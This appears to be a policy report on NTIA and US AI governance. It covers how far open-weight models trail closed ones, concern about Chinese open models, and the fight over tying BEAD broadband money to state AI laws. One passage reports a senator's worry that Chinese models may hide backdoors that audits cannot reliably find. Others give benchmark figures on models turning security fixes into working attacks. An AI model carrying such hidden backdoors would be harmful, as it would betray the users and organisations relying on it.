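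| Estimate | What it covers | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

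These figures do not show a clear trend. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured for models released between January and September 2025, but Epoch's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's new range. The two groups use different tests, so the difference may not mean much.

How far open models appear to lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and put the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, which may explain some of the difference. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished test.

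A model that is only months behind can also be much less capable. On a test of turning known flaws in browser software into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a closed model, scored 57. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. If open models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, they would reach that level between August and November, though AISI cautioned that its results could not predict this. In late October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

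The government may not be able to act within such a gap. NTIA's own study took nine months from Biden's order to the published report, longer than any gap in the table, and produced advice. A new law would probably take longer still. The White House seems able to move faster when it is worried, since its June 2026 order came about two months after the April jumps. Defense One connected the administration's change of approach to Mythos. But the White House asked for voluntary cooperation in that order, which is much easier to arrange than a ban on publishing weights.

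Monitoring can give a warning, but probably only a few months ahead. To use that time, a government would need to settle its thresholds, legal powers and responses beforehand. NTIA's grid was a sketch of how to do that. Without those decisions, the warning mostly helps people defending computer systems, who can fix weaknesses before attackers get an open model of similar ability.

### The Chinese lead

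NTIA had warned that restrictions would achieve little if other countries kept publishing capable models. That problem has grown because the leading open-weight models are now Chinese. CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. An American ban on publishing weights would not stop Z.ai, and it could make US companies more dependent on Chinese models by holding back American alternatives. A ban could still matter if an American developer wanted to publish a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

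Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Chinese open-weight models on 29 July 2026. Cotton (2026) called the models "dominant players" and cited an estimate that nearly 80 percent of US startups build applications on Chinese models. He was especially concerned that defense contractors were using tools from Cursor, a coding company whose agent runs on a Chinese model called Kimi. He wrote that such models might contain hidden backdoors and that auditing them gives only limited assurance. If he is right about auditing, open weights do not necessarily make a model easy to check.

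Cotton asked Lutnick to enforce strict export controls on advanced computing equipment, extend existing bans on DeepSeek to other Chinese models, and bar all federal contractors from using them. He wanted the administration to "actively nurture an open AI ecosystem" in the United States, and he did not propose restricting American model weights. A year earlier, the Action Plan had given NTIA a small part in pursuing a similar goal.

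## Broadband money and state AI laws under the Trump administration

Alan Davidson left NTIA in January 2025. Adam Cassady served as acting head, and Arielle Roth was sworn in on 30 July. According to her official NTIA biography, *Arielle Roth*, she came from the Senate Commerce Committee, where she directed telecommunications policy under its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas.

At Roth's nomination hearing that March, Cruz criticized the Biden administration's BEAD rules on matters such as climate resilience. He said Congress had never approved them and that they had "virtually nothing to do with BEAD's intended purpose", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nomination of Arielle Roth* (2026). Ten weeks later, Cruz asked Congress to approve a BEAD requirement about AI.

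Roth has mostly talked about AI as part of telecom. In Brookings' *A Conversation with NTIA Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth* (2026), she said AI "permeates all of our work" because networks use AI to run more efficiently and AI services need networks to reach customers. But when asked about her legacy, she named finishing BEAD, meeting NTIA's spectrum targets and getting people to think harder about screen time in schools. AI was a minor item in Davidson's answer to a similar question.

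### Cruz's $500 million

The House passed its 2025 budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation. According to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025), Cruz's committee replaced this with a proposal to add $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure and require states to pause their AI rules to be eligible. In *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* (2025), Stephanie Weiner, previously NTIA's chief counsel, explained that tying the moratorium to a grant program also helped with Senate procedure, because budget bills of this kind may contain only items that directly concern spending or revenue.

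The new money was 1.2 percent of the $42.45 billion already in the program. Split evenly among the 56 states and territories, it would have come to about $9 million each. Utah, for example, had a BEAD allocation of $317 million and a law requiring businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. If the new money had been divided in the same proportions as the old, Utah's share would have been about $3.7 million. A state could easily turn down that amount to keep its AI laws, but it would be much harder to risk losing $317 million.

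The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quoted Cruz as saying that only states that "voluntarily seek these funds" would have to pause their rules. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, thought the text put the whole program at risk.

The disagreement depended on how BEAD money is distributed. NTIA had already committed it to the states, but by June 2025 no state had committed any to the companies that would build the networks. Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the provision would block a state from taking this next step until it certified that it had paused its AI rules. NTIA could also take money back from states that did not comply.

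Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI reached a conclusion between the two senators' positions. In *The AI Moratorium* (2025), they found that the pause applied only to states that accepted new money, but that the clause on taking money back covered all BEAD grants, old and new.

| What the state does | Cruz's office | Bullock and Arnold | Cantwell |
|---|---|---|---|
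| Refuses the new money | Keeps its old money and its AI laws | Probably the same, unless Commerce withdraws the old money for another reason and attaches the pause when it returns it | Must still pause its AI laws before it can pay builders |
| Takes the new money, then enforces an AI law | Could lose its old money too | Could lose its old money too | Could lose its old money too |

All three therefore agreed that a state could put its entire BEAD grant at risk by accepting a few million dollars. They disagreed about whether a state could protect itself by refusing. Weiner leaned towards Cantwell's view, pointing out that a simple cross-reference would have limited the condition to the new money. She also noted that NTIA often adds terms when it approves a state's spending. Even if the text protected a state that refused the offer, the state might still have had to negotiate with an agency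 that wanted it to accept.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium, then negotiated a compromise with Cruz. According to Neenan (2025), in *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*, it would have cut the pause to five years and let states enforce laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses, if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Cantwell's office said the new text would let Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick force states to take the money. Cruz's office denied this.

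The deal collapsed during the Senate's marathon session of votes on the bill. Blackburn joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the amendment passed 99 to 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*, so Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Opposition was probably weaker than the margin suggests, since supporters had little reason to hold out once the deal had failed. Still, Congress had considered and rejected tying BEAD to state AI laws.

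### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed an order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025, with Cruz and Lutnick beside him. The order, published in the Federal Register, requires the commerce secretary to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list must at least include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. NTIA must then issue a policy notice making states with listed laws ineligible, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", for non-deployment funds, the BEAD money left over after states' construction plans. Both the list and the notice were due within 90 days, by 11 March 2026.

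The order makes a state ineligible only if Commerce has put one of the state's laws on the list.

By 2026 the leftover money came to about $21 billion, 42 times what Cruz had offered. Roth attributed the surplus to the administration's decision to favour the cheapest technology that met BEAD's standards. The order put at risk money that many states already expected, whereas Cruz had proposed extra money for states that paused their AI rules.

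The order is stricter about BEAD than about other grants. It tells agencies to consider letting a state with an objectionable AI law receive other discretionary grants if the state agrees not to enforce the law during the grant period, but it does not provide this option for BEAD. It also says the White House's proposed federal legislation should not override some state laws, including those on child safety and the state's own use of AI, but it does not apply these exemptions to the broadband condition.

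### Louisiana drops seven bills

Louisiana showed that the threat could work before NTIA had written any rules. Legislators there proposed nearly 20 AI bills in early 2026. By the end of March, six of them had shelved seven bills, according to Louisiana Illuminator's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026). Senate President Cameron Henry, a Republican, had two phone calls with the White House about AI legislation. A few legislators said Governor Jeff Landry's office had asked them to withdraw their bills.

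Jay Luneau, a Democratic senator, dropped a bill on insurers' use of AI. Vincent Cox, a Republican representative, dropped two bills, one to protect musicians from AI imitations and one to require employers to disclose their use of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026). "As much as I like my bills, our rural parishes need broadband," Cox said.

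The Louisiana governor's office had said the state's BEAD funding was $1.355 billion. The order put at risk only the money left over after construction, so under its terms Louisiana could have passed these bills without losing its planned networks. But legislators who hear that the White House may withhold broadband money are unlikely to distinguish the leftover funds from the rest, and nobody in Washington had said which bills would count as onerous.

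This uncertainty probably led Louisiana to give up more than it had to. In a policy paper on 20 March, the administration said that states should remain free to protect children. Louisiana legislators passed bills against sexual AI images of children in one chamber or the other, but they scrapped a bill that would have limited how chatbots interact with children. Other bills remained under consideration, including limits on mental health chatbots and a ban on AI-generated content in paid political advertisements.

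Utah legislators also backed away from AI regulation for fear of angering Trump, the Louisiana Illuminator reported. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that White House officials pressed for changes to Republican AI bills in Nebraska and Tennessee, but did not tie that pressure to broadband money.

Elsewhere the order had less effect. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story from June, reports that state legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in the year before. Illinois legislators had almost unanimously approved a bill requiring developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own safety policies. NTIA recommended something close to this under Davidson, but it would have to penalise Illinois if Commerce decided that such a law was onerous.

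### From a missed deadline to a new grant round

In February 2026, NTIA's chief of staff, Brooke Donilon, said the agency had been trying to narrow the definition of an onerous law. The March 11 deadline passed without the list or the notice. Axios reported in *Trump's missed AI deadlines* that neither had appeared more than a month later and that Commerce did not answer questions about them. Axios described both as hard to write for agencies that wanted them to survive in court. NTIA and Commerce also postponed their broader guidance on how states could spend the leftover money.

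On 30 June, Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, asked Roth at a House hearing whether NTIA would withhold funds from states that regulate AI. Roth replied that there was "no final decision" on the notice and that she would not prejudge the review, Roll Call reported. She promised that the result would comply with the law. California and Illinois were then the only states still waiting for approval of their construction plans, and Representative Nanette Barragán asked whether politics was the reason. Roth denied it, and NTIA approved both plans by early September.

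On 3 September NTIA announced that states could apply to use some of the $21 billion to connect homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed, for instance because the federal coverage map had changed or another subsidised project had fallen through. The agency left "other uses" to later guidance, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). The next day it said this guidance would not come right away, Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*.

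The new round could somewhat weaken the threat to withhold money over state AI laws, because the order withholds only money for purposes other than building networks, and that amount shrinks as NTIA puts more into construction. But NTIA did not say how much the round would cost, and in October it was still waiting for new coverage data to settle which locations qualified, according to Neenan (2026) in *NTIA Still Finalizing Eligible Locations for New BEAD Round*.

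Six senators, including Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, wrote to Lutnick and Roth at the end of September to demand the missing guidance, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026). In early December 2026, the AI condition was apparently still only an instruction from the president to the Commerce Department. There was no public sign that Commerce had identified any state law as onerous or that NTIA had made any state ineligible.

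### Whether NTIA may add the condition

The administration objects first to the cost of following 50 sets of rules, which the order says is hardest on start-ups. The order also says that some states try to regulate companies beyond their borders, and that Colorado's law on "algorithmic discrimination" may push models towards false results. In Louisiana, the Pelican Institute, a conservative think tank close to Governor Landry, argued that state rules would slow American companies in their competition with China.

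These are reasonable arguments for a national standard, but there isn't one yet. In June 2026, members of both parties heavily criticized a bipartisan House draft. For now, the order would discourage state rules without putting federal ones in their place.

Matsui objected that Congress created BEAD to connect people and "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". She also said California should not have to choose between its AI laws and connecting rural communities. The condition leaves construction money alone, so it would not directly cancel rural fiber lines. States would lose the remaining money, which they hope to use for purposes such as teaching digital skills, helping people afford devices and upgrading 911 systems. Many of these losses would affect rural residents, who have little to do with a dispute over how an insurer uses AI.

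NTIA's legal authority is harder to judge. The Supreme Court has long let Congress attach conditions to grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), it allowed Congress to withhold 5 percent of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. But the Court also requires conditions to relate to the purpose of the money and to be clear enough that a state knows what it is agreeing to. An agency also needs authority from Congress to add a condition. Every state had already signed a BEAD grant agreement, and Weiner pointed out that none of the agreements mentioned an AI moratorium.

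NTIA can reply that it rewrote BEAD's rules in June 2025, after committing the money, and that it requires states to promise faster permits at reasonable cost. In an attempt to link AI laws to broadband, the order also requires NTIA's notice to explain how a patchwork of AI rules threatens BEAD networks and the growth of AI applications that run on them.

That link looks weak, because a rule about AI in hiring cannot stop a company from laying cable the way a slow permit can. The better argument is that useful AI services give people a reason to buy broadband, so laws that hold back AI also reduce demand for the networks. But the same reasoning would let NTIA object to state laws on online gambling, streaming or almost any other internet business, and it is hard to believe that Congress meant to give it that much power in a broadband program.

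Opponents therefore seem to have the better legal argument, but the 99 to 1 vote helps them less than it might appear to. The Senate refused to add a condition but did not forbid NTIA from adding one under existing law. Opponents could also struggle in court. Weiner wrote that NTIA's BEAD decisions are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging federal agencies, and that judges review them under a standard that favours the agency. A state also has little to challenge until NTIA issues a notice, so Louisiana's legislators gave up their bills over a condition that no court could yet have examined.

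A dispute in California may show how far NTIA can use grant conditions to override state laws. The state accepted $1.4 billion in BEAD money in November 2026 but said it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality law, which makes internet providers treat all traffic alike, and its rules requiring some phone companies to serve anyone who asks. Consumer advocates had urged the state to refuse the money, fearing that NTIA's conditions would effectively cancel these laws, according to Neenan (2026) in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*. A letter from California's utility regulator did not change NTIA's position, Neenan (2026) reported in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*. If a court found that NTIA could not override even telecom laws through a grant, a condition about AI would be harder still to defend.

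### The rest of Commerce's AI work

NTIA's other AI work is closer to its traditional job. The agency gives grants for AI in wireless networks, and its policy office is working on the tasks it received in Trump's AI Action Plan, which include open models and American leadership in drones and robotics. Roth has also mentioned the overlap between AI and 6G, the next generation of mobile networks.

Other parts of the Commerce Department handle the most capable models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and has a role in the classified tests under the June 2026 order. The Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of advanced AI chips.
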